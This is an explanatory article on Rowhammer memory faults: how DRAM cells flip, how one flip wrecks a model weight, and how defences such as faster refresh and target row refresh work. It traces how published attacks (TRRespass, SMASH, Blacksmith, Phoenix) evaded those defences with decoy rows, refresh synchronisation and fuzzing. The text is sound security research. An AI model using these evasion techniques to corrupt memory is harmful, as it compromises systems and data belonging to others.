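# Rowhammer defences inside DRAM and how attackers defeated them

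## How DRAM stores data and how Rowhammer flips bits

Rowhammer is a fault in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of almost every computer, phone and graphics card. Rapidly opening one row of memory cells many thousands of times can change bits in the rows beside it, even though no program has written to those rows. Operating systems rely on memory to keep programs' data separate, so an attacker can use the fault to get around protections even when their software has no bugs. Researchers described it publicly in 2014. Memory makers have since built several generations of countermeasures into their chips, and attackers have found ways past many of them.

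### Cells, rows and banks

A DRAM cell consists of a capacitor, which holds charge, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to the wiring. The capacitor's charged and discharged states represent the two values of a bit. The cells form a grid. A horizontal wire, the wordline, switches the transistors of all the cells in one row. Vertical wires, the bitlines, carry the charge to the row buffer, a line of amplifiers that read the tiny charges and hold the result. A bank is a group of rows with its own row buffer. A two-gigabyte set of DDR3 chips, the main memory of the early 2010s, had eight banks of 32,768 rows, with 8 kilobytes in each row. In the newer DDR5 standard, every memory channel has two halves with 32 banks each, according to *Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold* (2023).

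To read a cell, the memory controller, a circuit on the processor, must first send an activate command, which raises the voltage on one wordline. Every capacitor in the row then shares its charge with its bitline. This destroys the stored value, so the row buffer reads the data and immediately writes the charge back. Reads and writes then go to the row buffer. To reach another row in the same bank, the controller must send a precharge command, which lowers the wordline and clears the buffer, and then activate the new row. Reading one open row a thousand times therefore takes a single activation, but if the reads alternate between two rows of the same bank, each read needs its own activation.

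Capacitors leak, so a cell left alone would lose its value. To prevent this, the controller regularly sends refresh commands, and on each one the chip opens and closes a batch of rows to restore their full charge. Refreshing a row is electrically the same operation as activating it. Every row must be refreshed within a period called the refresh window, which is 64 milliseconds for DDR3 and 32 milliseconds for DDR5. The controller spreads about 8,192 refresh commands over this window, which puts them 3.9 microseconds apart in DDR5.

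### The experiments of 2014

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, mounted 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers on test boards that let them control every command. They opened and closed each row every 55 nanoseconds for at least a full refresh window, then checked for flipped bits. They found flipped bits in 110 modules, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the worst module, about one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. As few as 139,000 activations were enough to flip a bit.

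The researchers varied the access pattern to find the cause. Repeatedly opening and closing a row flipped bits, whether they read from the row or wrote to it each time. Opening the row once and then reading or writing it many times flipped none. So the flips come from switching the wordline, not from the data traffic. Most flips appeared in rows whose addresses differed by one from the row under test. The row that the attacker activates is called the aggressor row, and the row whose bits may flip is called the victim row. The aggressor row keeps its data because each activation recharges it.

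The flips were also repeatable. In ten rounds of testing on three modules, 73 to 78 percent of the victim cells flipped every time, so an attacker can find a useful cell first and flip it again later. The ordinary test for leaky cells would not have caught the problem, because at most 700 of the roughly one million leakiest cells in each module were also victim cells.

Kim and colleagues showed that a program without special privileges could flip bits on Intel and AMD machines, but they left actual attacks to others. Seaborn and Dullien (2015), writing for Google's Project Zero security team, built two. In one, a normal Linux process flipped bits in the page tables, the records of which memory a process may use, and so gained access to all of the machine's memory. They also introduced the term "double-sided hammering" for activating both neighbours of a victim row in turn. Single-sided hammering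 activates a neighbour on only one side. They reported that on many machines, only double-sided hammering produced flips in a reasonable time.

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations of an aggressor row that flips a bit in a victim row. *MINT* (Qureshi, Qazi and Jaleel, 2024) explains that researchers quote it for either single-sided or double-sided hammering. A single-sided threshold counts the activations of one row, while a double-sided threshold counts the activations of each of two rows, so a double-sided threshold of 5,000 means 10,000 activations in total.

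### Why the neighbours gain or lose charge

In 2014 the physical cause of Rowhammer bit flips was still conjecture. Kim and colleagues suggested, among other things, that switching one wordline induces noise on the next and briefly turns its transistors partly on. Device simulations have since clarified much of the mechanism, and *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) combines them with measurements on DDR4 chips.

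While an aggressor's wordline is at high voltage, small nearby defects called charge traps capture electrons. When the voltage drops, the traps release them, and some drift through the silicon into the victim cell and lower its voltage. Each cycle moves very little charge, but after enough cycles a stored 1 reads as a 0. Other cells in the same victim row lie on the opposite side of their aggressor's wiring, where the electric field draws electrons out of the cell. Not all of them return, so a 0 can become a 1. Because modern chips use a staggered layout, a single aggressor row pushes electrons into half of the victim row's cells and pulls them out of the other half.

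Hammering from both sides speeds this up because, while one wordline is closed, the field of the open one helps move the electrons that traps on the far side have just released. In the simulations, this cut the total number of activations needed for a flip by about three quarters. The direction of the flip depended on where the simulated trap sat. A trap near one wordline favoured flips from 1 to 0, and a trap near the other favoured flips from 0 to 1. The measurements agree, with fewer than 7 percent of the cells that flipped under double-sided hammering doing so in both directions. Under single-sided hammering, the direction depends instead on which neighbouring row is hammered. If hammering the row on one side flips a DDR4 cell from 0 to 1, hammering the row on the other side flips it from 1 to 0. Kim and colleagues had concluded from their DDR3 chips that only charged cells flip, so that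 nearly every vulnerable cell has one fixed direction, but the DDR4 results do not support that.

### How many activations fit into a refresh window

Refreshing a victim row restores its charge, so the attacker has to reach the threshold before the next refresh. Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, give 46 nanoseconds as the shortest time between two activations of the same DDR5 bank. A refresh command arrives every 3,900 nanoseconds and, by the figure that Qureshi and colleagues use for a 32-gigabit chip, occupies the bank for 410 of them. That leaves 3,490 nanoseconds for activations in each interval, enough for just under 76. Over the whole window:

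(3,900 − 410) ÷ 46 × 8,192 ≈ 620,000 activations

Double-sided hammering splits these activations between two rows, 310,000 each. Recent DDR5 chips have double-sided thresholds between 5,000 and 12,000, according to Taneja and Qureshi, so the attacker has 26 to 62 times as many activations as a flip requires. At a threshold of 5,000, a flip takes about half a millisecond of the 32 available. Even at 12,000, the attacker can use 96 percent of the activations for other purposes, for instance on decoy rows that divert a defence.

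The surplus was smaller in 2014, when the maximum of 1.14 million activations was about eight times the threshold of 139,000. Thresholds have since fallen much faster than the refresh window has shrunk. All these activation counts are theoretical maximums for a single bank, and real attacks are slower. The test program of Kim and colleagues made about 12 million memory accesses a second on Intel processors, where a gap of 55 nanoseconds between accesses would have allowed 18 million. Even at that reduced rate, an attacker has far more activations than needed when the maximum is 26 or more times the threshold. For a rank, a set of chips that the controller addresses together, *DAPPER* (2025) puts the maximum at 11.8 million activations per window across 32 banks, all of which a defence has to monitor.

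### What one flipped bit does to a model weight

The weights of a neural network are the numbers it has learned, and many models store them in 16 bits each. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, work through the effect of a flip in the bfloat16 format, which has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and seven mantissa bits *m*. The stored value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × 1.*m*

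The mantissa holds the number's digits and the exponent holds its scale. For a weight of 0.5, the exponent field is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its top bit turns 126 into 254 and the weight into 2^127. The older float16 format has ten mantissa bits but only five exponent bits, so the same flip causes a smaller, though still large, change.

| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | Result in bfloat16 | Result in float16 |
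|---|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5039 | 0.5005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 32,768 |

A single mantissa flip can change a value by at most half. Exponent flips have no such limit, but their direction matters. Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and flipping it to 1 makes the weight enormous. Only larger weights have a 1 in that bit, and flipping it to 0 shrinks them almost to nothing. An attacker therefore needs a cell that is in the right place and flips in the right direction.

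Measurements on whole models agree with the arithmetic. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused Rowhammer flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card that held an image classifier, ResNet50, with float16 weights. In the worst of 50 attempts, a flip in the top exponent bit cut the classifier's accuracy from 80.26 to 0.08 percent, while the worst mantissa flip left it at 80.24 percent. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found a similar pattern in three language models. They injected simulated faults, one per run, and particular exponent bits accounted for the worst damage in float16.

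A few random errors can also damage a model. Ko and colleagues flipped bits at random in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. At a rate of one bit in ten billion, or about 13 flips among all the weights, its accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped noticeably. At ten times that rate, every trial ended at the level of guessing. ResNet-50 withstood the higher rate, and Ko and colleagues infer that language models are more fragile. But some of the difference must come from size, because ResNet-50 has roughly 300 times fewer weights, so far fewer of them are affected at the same error rate.

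### Error correction and the places for a defence

Servers commonly protect their memory with an error-correcting code, which stores extra bits alongside the data. The usual kind is SECDED, short for single-error correction, double-error detection. The smallest SECDED code stores one bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

- One wrong bit gives 0001. This is closer to 0000 than to 1111, and the decoder restores the 0.
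- Two wrong bits give 0011, which is equally far from both. The decoder can report an error but cannot repair it.
- Three wrong bits give 0111, exactly what a stored 1 with one wrong bit would look like. The decoder "corrects" it to 1111 and returns a wrong value with no warning.

Real modules use proportionally fewer check bits, typically eight for every 64 bits of data, but have the same limits. They can repair one error and detect two, but three or more can pass unnoticed. In one badly affected module, Kim and colleagues found 9.7 million 64-bit words with one victim cell, 181,856 with two, and 2,266 with three or more. SECDED would have repaired 98 percent of these damaged words, which is good protection against accidental errors but not against an attacker who can search for the other 2 percent.

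A defence can work through error correction, in the memory chip or in the memory controller. Error correction acts only after bits have flipped. Defences in the chip or controller can prevent the flips, usually by finding the aggressor rows and refreshing their neighbours in time. A chip's maker knows which rows are adjacent and how sensitive they are. But Qureshi and colleagues point out that the chip has only a few bytes per bank to track aggressors, and it normally has to fit the extra refreshes into time already set aside for ordinary ones. The controller can store more tracking data, but its designers don't know the physical order of the rows, which manufacturers don't disclose, and they have to allow for the most sensitive chip that anyone might install.

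Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, counted 48 designs for hardware defences from a decade of research. They doubt that error correction could replace these defences, because Rowhammer can flip too many bits at once for even a strong code to repair.

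## Refreshing memory more often

The most obvious defence against Rowhammer is to refresh rows sooner, before an attacker can reach the threshold. If the controller refreshes all the rows in 32 milliseconds instead of 64, about half as many activations fit between two refreshes of the same row. The controller doesn't have to identify neighbouring rows or detect an attack. Firmware, the software that sets up a computer when it starts, sets the refresh rate, so a manufacturer can change it on machines it has already sold. This is why faster refresh was the first Rowhammer defence to reach computers in use.

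### Doubled refresh in 2015

In tests that Kim and colleagues reported in 2014, the bit flips disappeared once they shortened the refresh window from 64 milliseconds to 8.2, which meant refreshing nearly eight times as often. This roughly fits the threshold they measured of 139,000 activations, which take 7.6 milliseconds at 55 nanoseconds each. Memory modules at the time spent between 1.4 and 4.5 percent of their time refreshing. Kim and colleagues estimated that the shorter window would raise this to between 11 and 35 percent, which they thought few systems could accept.

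Computer makers chose a smaller increase. In June 2015 Apple released Mac EFI Security Update 2015-001, which raised the memory refresh rate on Macs with vulnerable DDR3 memory. HP and Lenovo released similar updates. Manufacturers usually doubled the rate, which by Kim and colleagues' figures still allowed some 570,000 activations between refreshes, four times the threshold of their most sensitive module. Even their test program, at 12 million accesses a second, could have made 384,000 accesses in that time. Doubling the rate therefore helped modules with higher thresholds but left the most sensitive ones open to attack.

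Aweke, Yitbarek and colleagues (2016) confirmed this in *ANVIL* by flipping bits in DDR3 memory refreshed at twice the normal rate. Their fastest double-sided attack needed about 220,000 row accesses and took 15 milliseconds. This is less than half the 32-millisecond window at that rate, and would just fit within the 16 milliseconds that a quadrupled rate allows. Their defence, also called ANVIL, was software that used the processor's performance counters to detect suspicious access patterns, then read the rows next to the suspected aggressors to recharge them. This takes far fewer extra refreshes than recharging the whole memory more often, provided the software identifies the right rows.

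### The arithmetic for DDR5

DDR5 already has a refresh window of 32 milliseconds, the same as DDR3 with doubled refresh. Its chips are also much more sensitive. Dividing the 620,000 activations that fit into one window of a DDR5 bank by a double-sided threshold of 5,000, counted for both aggressor rows, gives the speed-up that refresh would need:

620,000 ÷ (2 × 5,000) = 62

If the 5,000 were a single-sided threshold, the answer would be 124.

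The refresh commands take up time too. On a 32-gigabit chip, each one occupies the banks for 410 of the 3,900 nanoseconds until the next, or 10.5 percent of the time. Sixty-two times as many commands would need about six and a half times as much time as there is. Refresh fills all of it at a far lower speed-up:

3,900 ÷ 410 ≈ 9.5

Smaller chips can be refreshed a little more often, because each refresh command recharges fewer rows. *PVAC* (2026), which proposes another Rowhammer defence, lists 295 nanoseconds per command for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip. At that speed, refresh takes 7.6 percent of the chip's time at the normal rate and all of it at about 13 times that rate.

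The simple division overstates the speed-up in one respect. As refresh takes more time, it also crowds out the attacker's activations, so their number falls faster than the window shrinks. At *k* times the normal rate, a bank of the 32-gigabit chip has room for

(3,900 ÷ *k* − 410) ÷ 46 × 8,192

activations between two refreshes of the same row, where 46 nanoseconds is the shortest time between activations and 8,192 is the number of refresh commands in a window.

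| Refresh rate | Share of time spent refreshing | Activations between two refreshes of a row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.5% | 620,000 |
| 2 times | 21% | 274,000 |
| 3 times | 32% | 158,000 |
| 8.4 times | 88% | 9,700 |
| 9.5 times | 100% | none |

Refreshing at 8.4 times the normal rate would thus stop the attack, but only because the memory would have become almost useless. Each bank would have time to open about one row between refresh commands. Even with a threshold of 12,000, at the upper end of the range that Taneja and Qureshi give for recent DDR5 chips, refresh would have to run at about seven times the normal rate and would take up three quarters of the memory's time.

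### Why tripled refresh stopped Phoenix

Faster refresh came back in 2025 as a supplement to the defences inside the chips. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules tested, all from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM maker, by hammering when the chips' own defence was barely monitoring memory accesses. Owners cannot update the logic inside a memory chip, but firmware can change the refresh rate. The researchers therefore recommended tripling it, which had stopped the bit flips on their test systems (The Hacker News, 2025).

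According to the table, an attacker still has 158,000 activations at three times the normal refresh rate, about sixteen times as many as a threshold of 5,000 requires. Phoenix had a much smaller margin because it could use only a fraction of the activations for its aggressor rows, and because the modules tested were far less sensitive than assumed above.

*System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* (Jattke, 2025), the doctoral thesis of one of the attack's developers, describes the shorter of the two Phoenix patterns. The pattern repeats every 128 refresh intervals. It hammers the aggressor rows in only 32 of them and activates decoy rows in the others to occupy the defence. Over a window of 8,192 intervals, this leaves 2,048 for hammering the aggressor rows. The modules used for the calculation needed an average of 103,300 activations for a bit flip, so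 the attacker had to fit about 50 into each of those 2,048 intervals, which was within the limit of 59 on Jattke's test board.

The attacker had somewhat more time than these numbers imply, because the chips were slow to refresh their rows. One module needed 11,054 refresh commands to refresh every row, instead of the usual 8,192. With this longer window, 38 activations in each usable interval were enough.

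Tripling the rate shortens the interval to 1,300 nanoseconds. If a refresh command still takes 295 of them, about 16 activations fit into the rest at the pace of the test board. Even with the module's longer window, this comes to

11,054 × (32 ÷ 128) × 16 ≈ 44,000

activations before the victim row's next refresh. The average row in that module needed 105,100, and the most sensitive one that Jattke measured needed 56,600. The other Phoenix pattern works on more sensitive modules but can hammer in less than a tenth of the intervals. The same calculation gives it about 24,000 activations, against a minimum of 29,300 in the module for which Jattke designed it.

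This explanation is an inference from Jattke's measurements at the normal refresh rate. It assumes that the chips' defence follows the same cycle, counted in refresh commands, when the commands come faster. Another of Jattke's experiments supports it. With 50 activations in each usable interval, the shorter pattern flipped bits in every tested row of one module within three refresh windows, but with 30 it flipped bits in only 23.5 percent of the rows after five windows. Tripling the refresh rate would reduce the number of activations per interval to about 15.

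Faster refresh could also strengthen the chips' own defence, target row refresh, which is undisclosed logic that picks out likely aggressor rows and recharges their neighbours. *PVAC* explains that the chip recharges these neighbours during part of the time set aside for ordinary refresh commands, so three times as many commands could mean three times as many opportunities to do it. Phoenix also has to track the refresh commands to time its hammering, and a shorter interval between them leaves less time for that tracking.

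Tripling the refresh rate would not protect a chip with a threshold of 5,000. If Phoenix could use a quarter of the intervals there too, it would still have about 40,000 activations, four times as many as it needed. The researchers did not present the faster rate as a lasting solution. According to SecurityWeek, they expected a complete defence to come from more principled methods, such as activation counters for every row, and warned that DDR5 chips from other manufacturers should not be considered protected.

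Tripling the refresh rate slowed SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of demanding programs, by an average of 8.4 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. On a 16-gigabit chip, tripling raises the share of time the memory spends on refresh from 7.6 to 22.7 percent. The slowdown is smaller than this increase of 15 percentage points because processors find much of their data in caches and can often do other work while they wait for the rest. A program that depends heavily on memory would probably slow down more than the average.

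### AMD's Mixed Refresh Mode

In March 2024, AMD listed refreshing memory faster than normal among its suggested mitigations for ZenHammer, a Rowhammer attack on its processors that preceded Phoenix. For Phoenix, AMD chose a different change to refresh. It gave motherboard makers new firmware packages for its Ryzen desktop processors, which allowed them to turn on a setting called Mixed Refresh Mode. Vulners' *Phoenix* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database, dates AMD's security bulletin, AMD-SB-7048, to 15 September 2025.

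By October 2026 this had become the default in new firmware for AM5 boards, the current Ryzen desktop platform, although the exact behaviour depends on the board maker. The news report is by Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*. Under the previous default, Normal Mode, the relevant setting was tRFC1, the time that the controller allows for a normal refresh command. Mixed Refresh Mode brings two other settings into use, tRFC2 and tRFCsb, which belong to other kinds of refresh command in the DDR5 standard. *PVAC* gives their timings for 16-gigabit chips:

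| Refresh command | Setting | Time between commands | Duration | Share of time each bank is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks, normal | tRFC1 | 3,900 ns | 295 ns | 7.6% |
| All banks, smaller batches | tRFC2 | 1,950 ns | 160 ns | 8.2% |
| One bank in each group | tRFCsb | 487.5 ns | 130 ns | 6.7% |

The last kind of command refreshes one bank in each group of four, while programs can still use the other three. Each bank's turn therefore comes every 1,950 nanoseconds.

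It is less clear how this stops Phoenix than how tripled refresh does. All three commands recharge every row once in 32 milliseconds, so switching between them doesn't by itself reduce the number of activations that fit into a window. It does change the rhythm of the refresh commands, which Phoenix has to stay in sync with for thousands of intervals, and it may change when the chip checks for aggressor rows. Either change could break the existing patterns. An attacker might be able to adapt to the new rhythm, whereas a shorter window would leave every pattern with fewer activations. When Phoenix became public, the ETH Zurich researchers had not yet verified that AMD's update worked, according to Tom's Hardware.

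The change caused trouble mainly for people who had tuned their memory by hand. Under Normal Mode, they could set tRFC2 and tRFCsb to very short times without noticing a problem, because the controller didn't use those settings. When the controller does use them, a time that is too short can let it access the chip before a refresh has finished. Antipov describes crashing applications, general instability and failures in memory training, when the controller adjusts its signals to the installed modules at start-up. Some EXPO and XMP profiles, which are ready-made settings for running memory above the standard speed, can cause the same problems. Manufacturers advise users to test the memory at its standard settings first. Going back to Normal Mode may cure the instability, but it also switches off the added protection.

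The slowdown from Mixed Refresh Mode is still unclear. Antipov points out that the 8.4 percent figure doesn't apply, because it comes from tripling the refresh rate and AMD made a different change. PC Games Hardware, the German magazine that described the new default, did not measure the slowdown. A guide on the hardware news site Wccftech recommends Normal Mode for games but calls the differences typically marginal. That advice is based on the experience of its writer and other users, and is of little use for judging the effect on servers or other machines with a heavy memory load.

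## Target row refresh in DDR4 and the attacks that evaded it

Faster refresh recharges every row, even though an attacker threatens only a few. DDR4, the successor to DDR3, brought a more selective defence called target row refresh (TRR). TRR keeps the ordinary refresh rate and adds refreshes only for rows whose neighbours are activated unusually often. It stopped all the Rowhammer patterns known when it arrived. By the end of 2021, researchers had learned how several versions of TRR worked and had flipped bits on every DDR4 module in two large test sets.

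### How TRR works

Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020), in *TRRespass*, divide TRR into a sampler, which looks for aggressor rows, and an inhibitor, which refreshes their victims. The two work together in three steps:

1. When the controller activates a row, the sampler may record the row's address. Some samplers count the activations of a few rows, while others pick out single activations at certain moments.
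2. Every 7.8 microseconds, the controller sends an ordinary refresh command and then has to leave the chip alone for a fixed time.
3. The chip uses this time to refresh the next batch of rows, as it would without TRR. On some or all of the refresh commands, it also refreshes the neighbours of a row that the sampler has recorded. Such an extra refresh is called a mitigating refresh.

The chip fits the mitigating refreshes into ordinary refreshes, so the controller sends no extra commands, but each ordinary refresh has time for only a few. A counter for every row would take up a lot of chip area, so the chip tracks a small number of rows and estimates which are activated most often.

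Samsung and Micron advertised their DDR4 memory as free of Rowhammer. Each module carries a small chip from which the processor reads the module's properties at start-up, including how many activations a row can withstand. This entry can be "untested", "unlimited" or a number between 200,000 and 700,000. Of the 42 DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues bought, 40 had the entry "unlimited". The manufacturers did not disclose how their samplers chose rows or how many rows the samplers could track, and published no proof that the method was safe.

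Ordinary PCs relied on TRR alone, because the Intel consumer processors that Frigo and colleagues tested had no Rowhammer defence of their own. At first the manufacturers' claims seemed to hold up, as single-sided and double-sided hammering flipped no bits on any of the 42 modules. But the cells had become more sensitive. When the researchers switched off refresh, and TRR with it, one module flipped bits after 25,000 activations of each of two aggressor rows, or 50,000 in total, compared with 139,000 for the most sensitive DDR3 module of 2014.

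### A table with four entries

To find out how TRR chose which rows to refresh, Frigo and colleagues used a programmable test board that let them send individual commands to the memory. On the oldest module in their set, they hammered some rows, sent a few refresh commands, and repeated this ten times. Double-sided hammering flipped 2,866 bits with no refresh command in each round, one bit with one command, and none with two. Each command evidently refreshed a single victim row. When they hammered more rows, additional refresh commands reduced the number of flips only up to the fourth command, and some flips remained however many they sent. They concluded that the sampler could hold four rows.

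A simplified example shows why such a small table fails. In this example, the chip records the first four different rows activated after each refresh command. On the next refresh command, it refreshes the neighbours of those rows and empties the table. There is time for 120 activations between refresh commands. Row V lies between the aggressor rows A and B, and one of its bits flips once A and B have each been activated 25,000 times since V was last refreshed. The attacker can also activate decoy rows elsewhere in the bank.

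| Accesses between two refresh commands | Rows in the table | Activations of A, and of B, before V is refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, 60 times | A, B | 60 |
| 2 decoys, A and B, 30 times | 2 decoys, A, B | 30 |
| 4 decoys, A and B, 20 times | 4 decoys | up to 163,840 |
| 4 decoys once, then A and B 58 times | 4 decoys | up to 475,136 |

With two decoys or none, the table has room for aggressor rows A and B, and the chip refreshes victim row V every 7.8 microseconds. Four decoys fill the table before A and B appear, so the chip refreshes V only on its ordinary schedule, once every 8,192 refresh commands. The attacker can activate each aggressor row only 20 times per 7.8-microsecond interval, but reaches 25,000 activations of each after 1,250 intervals. That takes about 10 of the 64 milliseconds between V's ordinary refreshes.

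The third pattern in the table works only if it starts with the same decoy after every refresh command. If it slips by one row, the chip's table holds three decoys and A, and the chip refreshes V. An interval could begin with any of six rows, and five of them lead to a refresh of V. An attacker therefore needs enough decoys and must synchronise the pattern with the refresh commands.

Real samplers are more complicated. In the module with the four-row sampler, bits flipped when the researchers hammered five rows at the normal refresh rate, but far fewer flipped when they hammered more than five, and they could not determine why. The sampler in another manufacturer's module appeared to hold six rows. It recorded the first activations after a refresh command, but its choice also depended on the rows' addresses. The researchers found a hammering pattern that worked well against this module on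 the test board, but it produced far fewer flips on a normal computer, probably because the processor's memory controller reorders requests.

### TRRespass and the search for patterns

Analysing every module in this way would have taken too long, so Frigo and colleagues used fuzzing, which in software testing means feeding a program many random inputs and watching for failures. Their fuzzer, TRRespass, generated random hammering patterns on an ordinary Intel desktop computer and checked the memory for flipped bits. It needed no information about the chip's design.

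TRRespass varied the number and positions of the rows in a pattern. It activated the rows in turn and equally often, because other orders had brought no improvement in the researchers' tests. The number of rows was limited because a bank can take only about 1.4 million activations in 64 milliseconds, enough to activate 28 rows 50,000 times each. The researchers called these patterns many-sided. The patterns have no fixed division between aggressors and decoys, because any row that the sampler misses can flip bits in its neighbours.

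TRRespass ran for at least six hours on each of the 42 modules and flipped bits on 13. Eleven of those 13 were rated to withstand unlimited activations. The most effective patterns used three rows on one manufacturer's modules and between 9 and 19 on the others. In 256 megabytes of memory, the best pattern flipped five bits on one module and 190,037 on another. On the worst module, the researchers needed 2.3 seconds to find a flip suitable for the page-table attack that Seaborn and Dullien had built in 2015. Of the modules they tried to exploit, the two with the fewest flips had none suitable for any of three known attacks. Three modules still flipped bits when refreshed at twice the normal rate. A simpler version of the fuzzer flipped bits on 5 of 13 phones.

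The fuzzer found no pattern that defeated the defences in the other 29 modules, but it may have missed one. Frigo and colleagues warned against treating those modules as immune.

### Reading the designs from leaking cells

*Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (Hassan, Tuğrul and colleagues, 2021) investigated how the samplers worked. Its method, U-TRR, used the fact that DRAM cells leak to detect refreshes that the chip carries out without reporting them.

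The experimenters first searched for rows that lose data after a known time without refresh, starting at 100 milliseconds, and tested each row a thousand times to confirm that this time was constant. Suppose a row loses its data after 200 milliseconds. The experimenters write data into it, switch off refresh and wait 100 milliseconds. They then hammer a neighbouring row, too few times to flip bits, and send one refresh command. After another 100 milliseconds they read the row. The data will be intact only if the refresh command recharged the row halfway through. Ordinary refreshes reach each row on a fixed schedule, so any refresh outside that schedule must come from TRR.

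The researchers varied which rows they hammered, how often and in what order, and so worked out the main features of the TRR designs in 45 DDR4 modules from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. They called the manufacturers A, B and C without saying which was which.

| Manufacturer | What the chip tracks | When it makes mitigating refreshes | Order of accesses that evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Activation counts for 16 rows per bank | Every 9th refresh command | Aggressors, then enough decoys to displace them from the table |
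| B | One sampled row, in most versions for the whole chip | Every 2nd, 4th or 9th refresh command | Aggressors, then decoys until the next mitigating refresh |
| C | Rows among the first 1,000 or 2,000 activations after a mitigating refresh | Every 8th, 9th or 17th refresh command, or later if it finds no suspect | Decoys, then aggressors until the next mitigating refresh |

Manufacturer A had the most elaborate design. Its mitigating refreshes alternated between the neighbours of the row with the highest activation count and those of the next row in the table. In 13 of this manufacturer's 15 modules, the chips refreshed two rows on each side of the suspected aggressor, probably because hammering can also flip bits two rows away. These chips also performed ordinary refreshes more than twice as often as the standard requires. But when a new row needed a place in the full table, the chip discarded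 the row with the lowest count, so an attacker could displace the aggressor rows by activating decoy rows. The attack flipped the most bits when each aggressor row received 26 activations per refresh interval. More activations raised the aggressors' counts too high for the decoys to displace them, while fewer left many victim rows too little disturbed.

In manufacturer B's chips, each newly sampled row replaced the previous one. The sampling seemed to be random or nearly random, and 2,000 consecutive activations of one row were enough for the chip to sample it reliably. An attacker could still hammer first and then use decoy rows to overwrite the record. In most versions all the banks shared one entry, so the decoys could be in a different bank.

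Manufacturer C's chips had the opposite weakness. They were more likely to select rows activated soon after a mitigating refresh, and they stopped monitoring after a certain number of activations. In the version that acted on every 17th refresh command, the limit was about 2,000, but a bank can take about 2,500 activations in 17 refresh intervals, so about a fifth of the time was unmonitored. An attacker had to put the decoys first, whereas manufacturer B's chips required them last. This helps to explain why no single pattern in TRRespass had worked on all the modules.

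Hassan and colleagues flipped bits on all 45 modules by using patterns fitted to each design. Ordinary single-sided and double-sided hammering had flipped no bits on any of them. The proportion of rows affected ranged from 1 percent in the most resistant module to more than 99.9 percent in many others. Some 64-bit words had as many as seven flipped bits, while a SECDED code is certain to detect no more than two. These experiments ran on a test board with exact control over every command, including refresh. An attacker's program would still have to produce the same timing on a normal computer.

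### Keeping in step with refresh

A program can't send refresh commands or see them directly, but it can detect refreshes by repeatedly timing its memory accesses, which are delayed at regular intervals while the memory refreshes. *ZenHammer* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to synchronise an access pattern with these refreshes. In hard synchronisation, the program waits for a delay and then restarts its pattern. In soft synchronisation, it leaves suitably long pauses in the pattern. The controller tends to send refresh commands when there is little traffic, so the commands gradually shift into the pauses and stay there.

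*SMASH* (de Ridder, Frigo and colleagues, 2021) introduced soft synchronisation and brought many-sided hammering to the web browser. An attacker there doesn't need to install a program, because JavaScript runs as soon as someone opens a web page. But JavaScript has much less control over memory than an ordinary program. It can't choose physical addresses, and a long many-sided pattern needs a large contiguous piece of physical memory. *SMASH* avoids this requirement by splitting the pattern into pairs of rows, each of which fits into a smaller piece.

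The attack controls its timing through the processor's cache, which holds copies of recently used data. The processor accesses the DRAM only when the requested data are missing from the cache, and this access can activate a row. By arranging the order of cache hits and misses, the script controls when rows are activated and when the memory has a pause. The complete attack took over the Firefox browser in 15 minutes on average.

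The benefit of synchronisation depends on the memory and the processor. In tests for Blacksmith, the next major attack, synchronising many-sided patterns produced more working patterns on some modules but did not flip bits on any additional modules. ZenHammer's gains on AMD processors were larger. Its first version flipped bits on five of ten DDR4 modules with a Zen 2 processor and on none with the newer Zen 3. With improved synchronisation and a higher activation rate, it flipped bits on seven modules with Zen 2 and six with Zen 3. The two changes were made together, so the improvement can't be credited to synchronisation alone.

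### Blacksmith and non-uniform patterns

All earlier software attacks had used uniform patterns, which activate every aggressor row the same number of times at regular intervals. These patterns produce the most activations, but a sampler that looks for frequently used rows can easily find the aggressors. Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues realised in *BLACKSMITH* that attackers no longer needed to hammer at the highest possible rate. DDR4 cells had become so sensitive that an attacker could use most of the activations for something else and still flip bits.

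There were too many possible access patterns to test them all. About 819,000 accesses fit into the 64 milliseconds between two refreshes of a row. If 10,000 of them have to go to the aggressor rows, there are more than 10^23,447 ways to distribute them. Purely random patterns flipped bits on 37.5 percent of the researchers' 40 modules, only slightly more than the 35 percent for many-sided patterns in the same test. But they flipped bits on some modules where many-sided patterns had not, which suggested that irregular patterns were worth pursuing.

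To narrow the search, the researchers placed one pair of aggressor rows at different points in a refresh interval and filled the remaining time with accesses to random rows. On one module, the interval had room for 100 accesses. Many starting positions produced no bit flips, but position 91 produced 140. Towards the end of the interval, the chip seemed to check only every fourth access. Hammering the pair twice in succession from position 78 raised the number of flips from 110 to 190, but the chip eventually caught longer bursts. A module from another manufacturer instead flipped the most bits when a burst of hammering filled almost a whole refresh interval and a long run of random accesses followed.

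The fuzzer that came out of these experiments, Blacksmith, describes each pair of rows in a pattern with three terms from signal processing:

- The frequency is how often the pattern returns to the pair.
- The phase is the position at which the pair first appears.
- The amplitude is how many times in succession the pattern hammers the pair on each visit.

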